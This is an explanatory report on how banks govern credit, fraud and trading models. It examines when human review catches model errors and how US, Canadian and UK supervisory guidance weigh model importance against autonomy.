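# Automated and human-supervised decisions in financial model risk governance

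## What model risk management is, and how models take part in decisions

Model risk management is how banks, insurers and other financial firms track and test their models, and limit the harm when a model is wrong or someone misuses a sound one. In this field, a model is a method that turns input data into estimates, scores or other results for business decisions. Banks use models to price loans, flag suspicious payments, calculate how much capital to hold, and trade.

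Some model results take effect without anyone reviewing the particular case, as when a computer refuses a loan or sends an order to an exchange. Others go to a person who reads them and then decides. The difference matters to regulators and courts, but many real arrangements are hard to classify.

### A credit score, a fraud score and a trading algorithm

A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind on a loan. To build one, analysts take the records of past borrowers, note who repaid and who did not, and fit a formula that weighs such things as missed payments, existing debts and the length of the credit history. The traditional formula is a logistic regression:

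z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, each b is a weight that the analysts estimated from past loans, and p is the estimated probability of default. Lenders usually convert p into points. The model only estimates the probability, which might be 3% for a new applicant. The lender chooses the cut-off that determines whether 3% is low enough for a loan.

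When a customer taps a card, a fraud model compares the amount, place and merchant with the customer's habits and with earlier frauds, and returns a score while the shop's terminal waits. Because fraud is rare, most of the payments it flags can be false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the model flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 frauds and 999 honest purchases, so about eleven flags in twelve are false alarms. Blocking every flagged payment would annoy many honest customers, and reviewing them all would take many analysts.

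"Trading algorithm" is a looser term. It covers programs that forecast prices and choose what to buy, and programs that start with a trade someone has already chosen, such as selling a million shares by the close, and divide it into smaller orders. The output is often an order rather than a score, and the market can fill a mistaken order before anyone has read it.

Only some of these programs count as models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Under this definition, a program that cuts an order into equal slices and sends one a minute is not a model, but it would be if it sized the slices using a statistical forecast of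 trading volume. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect in May 2027 and has a broader definition that includes judgmental assumptions and all AI methods that process data to generate results.

Model risk is the risk of harm from using models in decisions. A model may be wrong because the analysts used poor data or the world has changed since they built it, or someone may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a lender may make worse decisions if it applies a credit score that analysts fitted to salaried borrowers to the self-employed, even though the score itself is no worse. The Federal Reserve also notes that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if it is misused.

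### How a firm controls its models

Control starts with an inventory, because an institution can't check a model it doesn't know about. For each model that carries more than negligible risk, OSFI expects a record of the version in use, the data sources, the known limitations, the dates of the last and next reviews, and the people responsible. It distinguishes the owner, who coordinates the model's development and upkeep, from the developer, reviewer, approver and user. One person can hold more than one of these roles, but review must be independent of development. The record also lists the model's approved uses, which becomes important when a single score is used for several purposes.

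The firm then gives the model a risk rating. Inherent risk is the risk before controls are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains afterward. (American guidance uses "inherent" more narrowly, for risk from a model's assumptions, complexity and data.) The rating can draw on measurable factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio the model covers, and on judgments about factors such as the model's purpose, complexity and effect on customers. OSFI also includes the model's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person's approval, while the American agencies base their approach on materiality, or how much the model matters to the bank. The rating determines how thoroughly reviewers examine the model, how senior the approver must be and how often the firm checks performance.

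Validation is the independent test of whether a model is sound and fit for its use. Part of it examines the model's design. For a credit score, a validator would ask whether the inputs plausibly bear on repayment and whether the past borrowers resemble today's applicants. Another part, which the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. If a thousand borrowers each had an estimated 3% chance of default, about thirty should have defaulted, and if ninety did, something is wrong.

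Lenders can make that comparison only for the loans they approved, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Wrongful refusals therefore hardly show up in the data, and a validator has to look for them in other ways, such as checking how refused applicants fared with other lenders.

American guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get something changed. Standing matters because finding a fault in a model doesn't reduce the risk unless someone acts on it.

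An approver, often a committee, then decides whether the firm may use the model. Under the Canadian guideline, a firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it can justify the use or puts compensating measures in place, such as limits on what the model does. After deployment, the firm monitors performance because a model can drift as customers and products change and relationships that held in the old data weaken. Staff set thresholds in advance, and the model goes back for review if it breaches one. They may also track overrides, which are decisions in which a person departs from the model's output. OSFI lists "excessive overrides" among the reasons to retire a model, because frequent overrides indicate a problem with either the model or the staff who reject its results.

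These practices assess the model as a whole. A lender can learn from validation that its decisions are wrong for about 4% of applicants, but not which ones. Catching an error in an individual application usually requires a person to review the decision before it takes effect.

### Who decides the individual case

An automated decision takes effect from the model's output without a person acting on the individual case. In an advised decision, a person sees the model's output, can depart from it, and makes the decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can intervene, but decisions take effect without approval and are therefore still automated.

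The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked companies that sell AI to financial firms for the most advanced level of autonomy their products allow (*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 2026). Among 143 vendors, 21% said their most advanced products recommend while a person decides, 29% said they act once a person has approved, 26% said they act while a person can intervene, and 24% said they are fully autonomous. Among vendors of tools made for finance, 60% offered one of the two more autonomous levels, compared with 44% of vendors of general-purpose tools. The centre's explanation is that the specialised products have more of the regulatory rules and risk limits built in, and that work such as fraud detection leaves little time for a person to approve anything. These figures measure what vendors sell, and a bank can buy a product capable of full autonomy and still have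 a clerk approve every case.

Many firms run a mixed mode, in which the system decides some cases and people decide others. The trade site The Stack, reporting on a British survey from 2024, described systems that make a range of decisions on their own and need human oversight for "critical or ambiguous decisions". Mixed mode also covers cases where a person is formally in the loop but reviews each case so briefly that it is hard to say the person decides, such as an employee who clicks "confirm" on 600 refusals a day.

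The same model can be used for automated decisions in one setting and human-supervised decisions in another. A bank might use one credit score in four ways. For a small credit card, its website compares the score with a cut-off and decides automatically within seconds. For a mortgage, an underwriter decides after considering the score alongside payslips and a property valuation. When the bank adjusts the limits on existing cards each month, the changes may go through in bulk while a manager watches a dashboard and can halt the run. For personal loans, the bank may approve high scores, refuse low ones and send the rest to a reviewer. The scoring formula is the same in all four cases, but the chance that a person will notice when it misjudges someone is different.

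Fraud scores and trading programs can also be used in different modes. A bank can block a payment based on the score alone, or hold it until an analyst has reviewed it. A trader can read a program's suggestions and place the orders by hand, or let the program trade within limits and monitor the positions.

This is why a single, fixed risk rating for a model can mislead. The Federal Reserve observes that a similar model may present different risks at two banks, and warns that extending a model beyond its original application brings additional risk. Moving a score from the underwriter's desk to the website is such an extension, even if the code is unchanged. Regulators have started to set requirements based on how a model takes part in decisions. The JFSC, Jersey's financial regulator, suggests stronger controls where AI systems act "without real-time human approval". It uses that phrase to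 describe AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

The labels, however, are not reliable. In a blog post about bank staff who review money-laundering alerts, Prove AI, which sells AI auditing tools and so has a commercial interest, describes four arrangements called "human in the loop". In the first, an analyst approves the handling of every alert before it closes. In the second, the system closes alerts below a risk threshold and analysts see only the rest. In the third, the system closes every alert and a quality team checks a sample afterwards. In the fourth, a person signs off a whole batch at the end of the period, generally after the results have been passed on. Only the first arrangement meets the ordinary definition of "in the loop".

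The company proposes reporting the share of items that a person reviewed, and says it knows of nobody who does this. The proposal seems good, because a bank's documents can describe a queue where people review everything in the same way as one where they review 4%. Worse, the share can change without anyone deciding that it should. If a manager raises the threshold to clear a backlog, fewer alerts reach an analyst, but the documents stay the same.

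### What a reviewer can catch: an invented lender

An invented example shows how much the share matters. A lender receives 10,000 applications, and its model and cut-off together produce 400 wrong decisions. A decision to lend or refuse is wrong if the lender would reverse it knowing all the facts. (A real lender could not count these exactly, for the reason given above about refused applicants.) The lender sends 1,500 of the applications to a reviewer, who catches half of the errors among them. The other 8,500 decisions take effect automatically.

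If errors are spread evenly over the applications, the 15% that the reviewer reads contain 15% of the errors, or 60. A reviewer who catches half of them reads 1,500 files to remove only 30 errors, or 7.5% of the total.

A lender would normally do better than this by choosing which cases to refer. Suppose the 1,500 referred cases are the hard ones and contain 180 of the 400 errors. With the same skill as before, the reviewer now removes 90 errors, or 22.5% of the total.

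The rule behind both results is a multiplication:

share of errors caught = share of errors that reach a reviewer × the reviewer's catch rate

In the better case, that is 45% × 50% = 22.5%. Under this rule, even a perfect reviewer could catch at most 45% of the errors, because the other 220 are among the 8,500 applications that nobody read.

Reviewers also make mistakes. The model decided 1,320 of the 1,500 hard cases correctly. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of those correct decisions, that adds 66 errors and cuts the improvement from 90 to 24. If the model's errors are evenly spread, the result is worse than with no review.

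| | Errors spread evenly | Hard cases referred |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,500 referred cases | 60 | 180 |
| Errors the reviewer catches (half) | 30 | 90 |
| Correct decisions among the referred cases | 1,440 | 1,320 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned (5%) | 72 | 66 |
| Net effect of the review | 42 more errors | 24 fewer errors |
| Errors left in 10,000 applications | 442 | 376 |

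If the lender refers the hard cases, review stops helping once the reviewer's wrong-overturn rate exceeds 90 / 1,320, or about 6.8%. If errors are spread evenly, the limit is 30 / 1,440, or about 2.1%, which is a demanding standard for a reviewer with many files. The case for review therefore depends heavily on how well the lender picks the files to refer.

Choosing which cases to refer for human review is difficult. A common method is to refer those with scores close to the cut-off, where the model separates applicants least clearly. This works for genuinely borderline cases, but it can miss an applicant whose record contains somebody else's unpaid debt, because the bad data may produce a score far below the cut-off and an automatic refusal. The actuaries' professional body IFoA (2026) warns that AI outputs can be "useful, confident, and wrong at the same time", and a referral rule based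 on the model's confidence will miss errors of that kind.

The example also simplifies by treating all errors alike. A bad loan may cost the lender thousands, while a wrongful refusal costs it some interest and may hurt the applicant a good deal more. If the errors a reviewer corrects are mostly bad loans and the errors they introduce are mostly wrongful refusals, the review could look useful in the lender's accounts but harmful to applicants.

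### Automation bias and the meaning of an override

The catch rate of one half was an assumption, and it is the least reliable number in the example. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even diligent reviewers. A reviewer who has seen the model be right in 88 of 100 referred cases, the proportion in the example, has a decent reason to expect it to be right in the next one, and with a long queue waiting, can easily rely on that expectation instead of checking. If the catch rate drops from a half to a tenth, the reviewer finds 18 errors instead of 90, or 4.5% of the total, while the number of files with human approval stays at 1,500.

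Automation bias also reduces the number of correct decisions a reviewer overturns, because the reviewer defers to the model. A reviewer who always defers neither adds nor removes errors, but must still be paid. A reviewer who generally distrusts the model catches more of its errors but also overturns more correct decisions. Researchers have run experiments in lending to measure the benefits and drawbacks of human review, and the invented figures here are no substitute for their results.

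Override counts are easy to misread. The reviewer of the hard cases makes 156 overrides, or 10.4% of the files, of which 90 are right and 66 wrong. Somebody who sees only the total cannot tell this reviewer from one who overturns 156 decisions at random. A very low count can mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading the files. To find out, the firm has to follow up a sample of both overridden and accepted cases and check who was right, which few firms would do without some push from a validator or a regulator.

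### Three questions for any case

When a model-based decision goes wrong, the way the model took part in it affects who could have caught the error, who is accountable for it, and what the oversight consisted of.

The invented lender's reviewer never saw 220 of the errors, so no one could have caught those individually. Only a validator or a member of the monitoring team could have noticed them, as a pattern, probably months later. The reviewer did have a chance to catch each error in the referred files. Automation can also make the pattern bigger. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that as decisions become more automated, errors become harder to detect and may spread faster across products and institutions. This is the centre's interpretation of its respondents' worries, not a measurement. Errors can spread this way because a wrong setting affects every file until somebody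 changes it, whereas a careless underwriter makes mistakes one file at a time.

Responsibility for an error depends on law and contract as well as organisation, and the people involved disagree about who should bear it. In the centre's survey, 38% of financial regulators said the regulated financial firm should bear primary responsibility for harm from AI, but only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed. The most common answer among firms, at 35%, was to decide case by case. Responsibility is no easier to assign within a firm, because the owner, the approver and the reviewer all contributed to the result. The reviewer's name is on the file, but the reviewer may have had the least influence over which files arrived and how many.

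Saying that "a human was in the loop" does not establish what the oversight consisted of. Bénédicte Nolens and Jack Lee of the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, write in a report of giving supervisors and risk officers the means for "meaningful, rather than perfunctory, oversight". To tell which kind a firm had, an investigator would need to know how many cases the reviewer saw, how long each one took, whether the reviewer had any information beyond the score, and whether overriding the model required a manager's signature when accepting its result did not.

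## Bank guidance in the United States and Canada: importance or autonomy

Regulators in the United States and Canada both expect banks to apply stricter controls to riskier models. Under the American guidance, a model's risk depends largely on how much it matters to the bank, whether or not a person approves its results. The Canadian guideline also takes autonomy into account, so a model is considered riskier if nobody approves its results.

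### SR 11-7 and the meaning of an override

For fifteen years the main American guidance was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and its wording appears in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). SR 11-7 defined a model more broadly than current guidance does. It did not require a method to be complex, and it included methods based on expert opinion if their output was a number.

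The agencies wanted people with no stake in the result to validate each model, and the bank to review every model at least once a year. If validators found serious faults, the bank was to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until the faults were fixed.

US bank regulators were wary of relying on a model's users to criticise it. Users tend to question the parts that affect their own results, and they are less likely to challenge an outcome that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume will probably query a refusal sooner than an approval. This is a problem wherever a person is supposed to catch the model's errors, because that person may look only for errors that work against them.

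According to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, model risk rises with complexity, uncertainty about inputs, breadth of use and potential impact. The letter does not list whether a person decides each case as a factor. The guidance discussed people's role in decisions mainly when it covered overrides. The agencies expected banks to record why staff had overridden a model's output and to track how those cases turned out. They saw an override as a sign that the model was not working as intended or had limitations. If staff overrode it often, or if their overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed rebuilding.

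Under this advice, a reviewer's successful overrides counted as evidence against the model. A bank that followed it would find out what its reviewers knew, build that into the next version of the model and expect fewer overrides afterwards. This is sensible when underwriters keep approving the same sort of applicant, such as people with large deposits that the score does not count. It is less useful for an occasional file that includes another person's debt, because a reviewer will be just as necessary with the next version.

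### SR 26-2: four influences on risk

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. In it, the Federal Reserve names four influences on model risk: inherent risk, exposure, purpose and use.

Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, complexity, input quality and data constraints. Exposure is the significance of the output to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. The bank also judges the model's purpose, and models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. Exposure and purpose together make up materiality, and the bank considers inherent risk in light of it. A simpler model that governs a large loan book warrants closer attention than a complicated one that affects very little, which may need only occasional monitoring.

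Use, the fourth influence, has no definition of its own. The Federal Reserve's warnings about misusing a model or extending it to new tasks come closest, but the Federal Reserve never distinguishes between a score that an underwriter reads and a score that triggers an automatic loan refusal.

A bank could use exposure to account for the distinction between automated and human-supervised decisions. If exposure means the significance of a model's output to decisions, an output that determines a decision by itself is presumably more significant than one that an underwriter weighs against payslips. But the Federal Reserve's own examples are larger portfolios and larger business impact, and a bank that considered only those would still be following the text.

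The new guidance also drops the yearly review, and the timing of validation now depends on the model and on practical constraints. It omits the earlier passage on overrides as well. The Federal Reserve still values feedback from users, but it no longer suggests that banks count the cases in which users overrode the model or check whether those users were right.

The agencies state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but could object if a neglected model was leading the bank into unsafe lending.

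The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's version of the 2011 text had a general threshold of $1 billion. The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A small lender that buys one simple scoring product and uses it to approve loans without human review would not obviously meet either condition.

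### Rules that fall outside the definition

SR 26-2 leaves out fixed (deterministic) rules, which could include "refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past two years".

An automated decision usually has two parts. For example, a model estimates that an applicant has a 6% chance of default, and a rule refuses everyone above 5%. The estimate clearly falls under the guidance. Whether the rule does too depends on where the 5% came from. If analysts derived it from a statistical study of losses and profits, there is theory behind it. If a manager picked it because it had worked at another bank, the bank could argue that the rule is outside the guidance, even though the applicant is refused at that step.

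There are reasonable grounds for the exclusion. A rule that adds two numbers does not need a statistician's review, and SR 11-7's broad definition could cover a great many spreadsheets. But a simple rule can have large effects even though it is easy to inspect. British regulators ask banks to consider some model controls for simple rules that are important.

### The withdrawn guidance on credit scoring

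When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC also withdrew older texts, which it lists in *Model Risk Management* (2026). They include the model risk booklet of its examiners' handbook and Bulletin 1997-24, on credit scoring. The bulletin was nearly thirty years old and partly dated, but it directly addressed the difference between automated and advised decisions.

Under the OCC's bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bank could use a score as the sole or primary factor in a credit decision, or as one factor among several. If the decision rested on the score alone, regular validation was "particularly critical". If an underwriter's judgment also counted, the bank was to confirm that both the model and the judgment were valid.

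The OCC sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows management's special rule for certain applications. An informational override uses a fact that the score leaves out, such as collateral. An intuitive override rests on what the OCC called "gut feeling". The OCC expected banks to track the volume and results of each kind, set a maximum rate, and phase out overrides whose results did not justify them. The acceptable number of overrides depended partly on whether a person used the score as a tool or an automated system used it to make the decision.

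It also defined two rates:

high-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off / all applicants above the cut-off

low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off / all applicants below the cut-off

The definitions matter most in mixed mode. Some banks used a band of scores, such as 190 to 210, instead of a single cut-off, and sent everyone inside it to an analyst. They left the band out of their override figures. The OCC thought this inappropriate and recommended calculating overrides with the top of the band, 210, as the cut-off.

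In a hypothetical example, 600 of 1,000 applicants score above 210, 150 fall inside the band and 250 score below it. Staff refuse 30 of the applicants above 210, and approve 60 inside the band and 10 below it. The high-side rate is 30 / 600, or 5%, on either method. The low-side rate is 10 / 250, or 4%, if the bank ignores the band, and 70 / 400, or 17.5%, on the OCC's method, which includes the band.

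The banks' argument was reasonable, since an analyst asked to judge a borderline file is not really overriding the model. But leaving out the band removes the cases that people decide, so a manager who sees the 4% figure cannot tell how those decisions turned out. The OCC wanted banks to evaluate those decisions because they showed how well the score worked for marginal applicants.

Overrides also raised concerns under American fair lending law, which forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics. The OCC reasoned that if scores alone decide, applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so giving them different results is not unequal treatment. Staff could still discriminate before scoring, by helping one applicant to improve an application and not another. Where a bank allowed overrides, they could also discriminate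 afterwards. Examiners therefore compared applicants whom staff had approved by override with applicants from protected groups who had scored about as well and been refused. Banks were to set rules for who could override a score and when.

The statute remains in force without the bulletin, and a careful bank will keep tracking its overrides even though no current American model risk guidance suggests doing so.

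### AI agents, and a request that has not appeared

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems of AI, especially those of agents, by themselves.

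In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of it. Supervisors had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a September 2026 executive order that renamed artificial intelligence in federal usage. The framework covers ordinary banking uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

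In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" to it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human on the loop needs both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". That condition would exclude a manager who has the authority to halt a run but learns of it the next morning. The OCC also suggests considering reversibility and operating volume when deciding how much human involvement a use needs. As Morrison Foerster notes, the framework sets no new expectations for banks, and its advice describes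 what a bank "may" or "could" do.

Suppose a bank wants to refuse loans without human review. If it uses a plain rule with no theory behind it, SR 26-2 does not apply. If it uses a statistical score, SR 26-2 applies but does not treat the lack of human review as a separate factor. If it uses an AI agent, examiners have a framework in which the lack of human review is a main consideration. The applicant's position is the same in all three cases. The OCC's principle is that consequences should matter more than technology, so it is rather odd that technology largely determines which of the two documents a bank has to look at.

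### Canada adds autonomy

Canada's regulator, OSFI, was asked during its consultation on Guideline E-23 how firms should treat generative AI, and it replied that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. It deliberately kept its definition of a model broad. A bank may give a tool that summarises documents a low risk rating, or decide that its risk is negligible, but it must first assess the tool.

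OSFI published the final text in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. The version in force until then, *Enterprise-Wide Model Risk Management for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2017), is narrower. It suggests rating models by factors such as portfolio size, capital impact, age, complexity, purpose and strategic importance, with no mention of autonomy.

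The new guideline addresses autonomy at several points in a model's life. When a bank proposes an AI model, the model's owner should consider whether it needs "alternative controls", especially if it is autonomous or if nobody can readily see how it works. Autonomy is also a factor in the model's risk rating, and it can affect how well the bank must be able to explain the model's results. Once the model is running, the bank needs ways to handle decisions the model makes by itself.

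OSFI does not define autonomy, though, and the word has two meanings in this field. A model may act without anyone's approval, or it may change its own settings as new data arrive. A traditional credit-scoring model on a website is autonomous in the first sense, but its formula stays fixed until an analyst changes it. A self-adjusting model that advises an underwriter is autonomous only in the second. OSFI mentions both autonomous decision-making and "autonomous re-parametrization" as matters for monitoring, so it evidently means both. A bank that applies the term only to self-adjusting AI could overlook its simplest automated decisions.

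Involving a person in the decision may raise the standard of explanation that the model has to meet. An automated refusal needs an explanation that the applicant and the validator can follow later. An underwriter needs one for each case before deciding, because it is hard to disagree sensibly with a number alone.

OSFI lists excessive overrides as a possible reason to retire a model, but a fully automatic model has no reviewers to override it. A bank that removes its reviewers therefore loses this warning sign and would have to find a substitute, perhaps by having analysts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score and comparing their decisions with the model's.

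### Is the reviewer part of the risk, or a control on it?

OSFI wants banks to base the rating on inherent risk, before controls. Residual risk is useful for reporting to senior management, but OSFI does not expect it to drive "the primary governance and oversight of models". If controls could lower the rating, a bank might claim strong controls, receive a low rating and then examine the controls less often.

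An analyst who approves each decision is hard to place in this scheme. One can read E-23 as treating the analyst as part of how the bank uses the model. OSFI lists autonomy as a factor in inherent risk, and a model is less autonomous if a person must approve each result before it takes effect. The risk rating also reflects a model's impact "from usage", and a material change in use is a reason to revise the rating. On this reading, human approval lowers the rating, and removing that approval should prompt the bank to rate the model again.

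One can also read the guideline as treating the analyst as a control, because the analyst is there to stop the model's mistakes from reaching customers. The model's formula, data and error rate are the same whether or not anyone checks the results. OSFI defines residual risk as what remains after controls, validation, monitoring and "other risk-mitigating measures", a phrase that presumably includes human review, since it is such a common measure. On this reading, adding an analyst leaves the model's rating unchanged and reduces only the residual risk.

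During the consultation, firms asked OSFI for lighter treatment of models that they run only once or occasionally. OSFI refused, and warned in its reply that such a model's rating "may be higher than originally expected", because controls in the normal production environment might no longer reduce the risk. This suggests that controls can lower a rating, which is hard to reconcile with a rating made before controls are considered. However, the reply concerns technical controls in production systems, and OSFI may not have had reviewers in mind.

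The wording favours treating the analyst as part of the use, since otherwise it is unclear why the list would include autonomy. The purpose of an inherent rating favours leaving the analyst out. A bank could respect both the wording and the purpose by accepting that an analyst's approval lowers autonomy, but giving the lower score only where it has evidence that analysts find errors. OSFI does not require that evidence for the rating.

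### One credit-limit model under both rulebooks

Suppose a large bank has $6 billion of credit card lending. Each month a statistical model estimates how likely customers are to default at different credit limits and proposes 40,000 changes to those limits. At first the changes take effect overnight. Later the bank hires twenty analysts and requires one of them to approve each change. With twenty working days in the month, each analyst handles 100 changes a day and has four and a half minutes for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

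Under SR 26-2, the bank might judge the inherent risk to be medium, because the method is well understood but depends on customers' stated incomes. Exposure rates high because the portfolio is large, and purpose rates high because the bank uses the model to manage credit risk. The bank would probably rate the model as high risk overall, and hiring the analysts does not change any of these judgments.

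E-23 does not prescribe a scoring system either, so the bank has to create its own. Here it scores six factors from 1 to 3 and treats a total of 14 or more as high risk.

| Factor | Automatic | Analyst approves, review counted as use | Analyst approves, review counted as control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio size and growth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Business purpose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Complexity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
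| Autonomy | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reliability of data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on customers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Rating | High | Medium | High |

The rulebooks produce different ratings only if the Canadian bank counts the analysts as part of the model's use. Even then, the difference depends on the bank's scoring choices. If the bank had set the threshold for high risk at 13, all three columns would be rated high. OSFI also lists complexity and autonomy as one item. If a bank scored them together, using the higher of the two, the gap between automatic and approved decisions would shrink from two points to one.

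If the rating changes, the frequency of review can change too. OSFI leaves the interval to the bank, so this bank might have independent reviewers examine high-risk models every year and medium-risk models every three years. Hiring the analysts would then remove two of the next three independent reviews by lowering the model's rating from high to medium. Under SR 11-7, the model would have had some kind of review every year either way.

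Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many errors the analysts catch. If 2% of the proposed limits are wrong, 800 wrong limits take effect each month in the automatic system. If analysts catch half of them, 400 still take effect, and if they catch a tenth, 720 do. (Both figures ignore good proposals that the analysts wrongly reject.) In the middle column of the table, the model is medium risk in both cases, because the score depends on whether somebody approves the changes, not on how well they do it.

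### The case for each approach

Under the American approach, a bank cannot lower a model's importance just by having someone confirm its outputs, so it gets no credit for a reviewer who does nothing. The size of a loan book is easier to verify than how carefully analysts review those outputs. The approach also does not assume that a model is harmless because it only gives advice. If underwriters accept nearly all of a model's recommendations, the model in effect determines the outcome and should receive the same scrutiny as one that makes decisions automatically.

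A rating based on importance does not account for how human approval catches errors and slows the damage they cause. If a data fault multiplied every customer's income by ten, the automatic system would put 40,000 excessive credit limits into effect overnight. The twenty analysts could approve at most 2,000 on the first day, and only one of them would have to notice that students were getting limits of $50,000. Reducing the limits afterwards would not undo what customers had already spent.

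E-23 handles this case better because assessing autonomy leads a bank to consider what will replace the analysts. The replacement could be a simple program that halts the run if the average limit rises by more than 10%. That would stop this fault before any customer noticed and cost far less than twenty salaries. But it would not help a single customer whose file contains another person's income, so the bank might keep a few analysts for complaints and unusual cases.

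OSFI also includes effects on customers among its rating factors, while SR 26-2 defines model risk by adverse financial consequences and measures exposure by significance to the bank. Under the American guidance, wrongly refusing several hundred people in a small loan programme may therefore barely affect a model's rating. In Canada, those refusals could raise the rating, though the bank again decides by how much.

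On balance, autonomy belongs in the rating, mainly because a bank that must score it will notice when it changes. The danger is that under E-23 a bank can claim a lower rating for human approval without showing that the approval catches any errors. A bank could test this by following up both the cases where staff overrode the model and those where they accepted its output. The American texts of 1997 and 2011 called for only the work on overrides, and the agencies have now withdrawn both texts.

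## The United Kingdom: model rules, autonomy in practice and doubts about human review

Britain's bank regulator rates models by their importance and complexity, whether or not a person makes the final decision. It also expects each bank it covers to name a senior manager who is responsible for how the bank controls its models. Since late 2025, bankers and officials in Britain have questioned whether having a person approve each decision is still a useful safeguard as AI agents do more of the work.

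### SS1/23 and its five principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its principles for model risk, *SS1/23*, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to British banks, building societies and major investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. They don't apply to a small lender without that permission, even if software makes all its lending decisions.

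The full text, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, sets out five principles:

1. A bank should know which models it has and rank them by risk.
2. The board should decide how much model risk to accept, and a senior manager should be accountable for the controls.
3. Developers should test each model against its purpose and record its weaknesses.
4. Independent staff should validate models, and do so again at intervals.
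5. When a model performs badly, the bank should adjust its output or restrict its use.

The PRA applies these principles regardless of technology, so unlike the American guidance, they contain no blanket exemption for generative AI and agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the principles deliberately included factors relevant to AI, and that the Bank intended to build on them during 2026 (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

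### How banks rank their models

Banks sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity. A model's tier determines how thoroughly validators examine it and how often staff monitor it. Materiality includes the value of the portfolio, the number of customers, the model's purpose and its possible effect on the bank's solvency. Complexity covers the data, the method, how the bank has implemented the model and how heavily the bank uses it. For newer techniques, a bank may also consider how well people can understand the model and whether it could be biased.

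Neither list includes who makes the final decision, so in the earlier credit-limit example, hiring analysts to approve the changes would probably leave the tier as it was. The PRA's definition of inherent risk supports this reading because it excludes "management or mitigating actions", and an analyst's review to stop bad changes would most naturally count as such an action. Canada's guideline leaves that point open.

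A British bank's model inventory could still reveal that a model has moved from advising staff to making decisions, because the PRA expects banks to use the inventory to compare each model's intended use with its actual use. If the entry reads "helps underwriters assess personal loans", a validator can see that automatically refusing online applicants on the score alone is a different use. The PRA treats use outside the intended purpose as an exception, and for important models it expects exceptions to be temporary and supported by senior management. But if the entry reads only "personal loans", the comparison won't reveal the change.

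The PRA also lists analysis of overrides among the tests for monitoring a model, which the American agencies no longer do. However, it uses "override" mainly for adjustments to a model's output that compensate for a known weakness, such as raising all predicted losses by 10% because the model's data include no recession like the current one. A bank could study those adjustments carefully and never check whether its underwriters were right to overrule the score on individual loans.

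### Complicated rules and models that change themselves

Fixed rules are not models under the PRA's definition unless they apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory. But if a rule-based method is complex and materially affects business decisions, the PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to it.

A bank might block payments using 300 handwritten rules, many with exceptions that depend on other rules. No one can easily predict whether the whole set will block a particular payment, so testing it like a model makes sense. The rule "refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past two years" may affect more people, but it isn't complex. For that rule, the PRA expects only sound and clearly documented management controls. Even for the 300 rules, the duty is light, because the bank can consider the framework and decide against it. But it has to look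 at the rules first, which the American guidance does not require.

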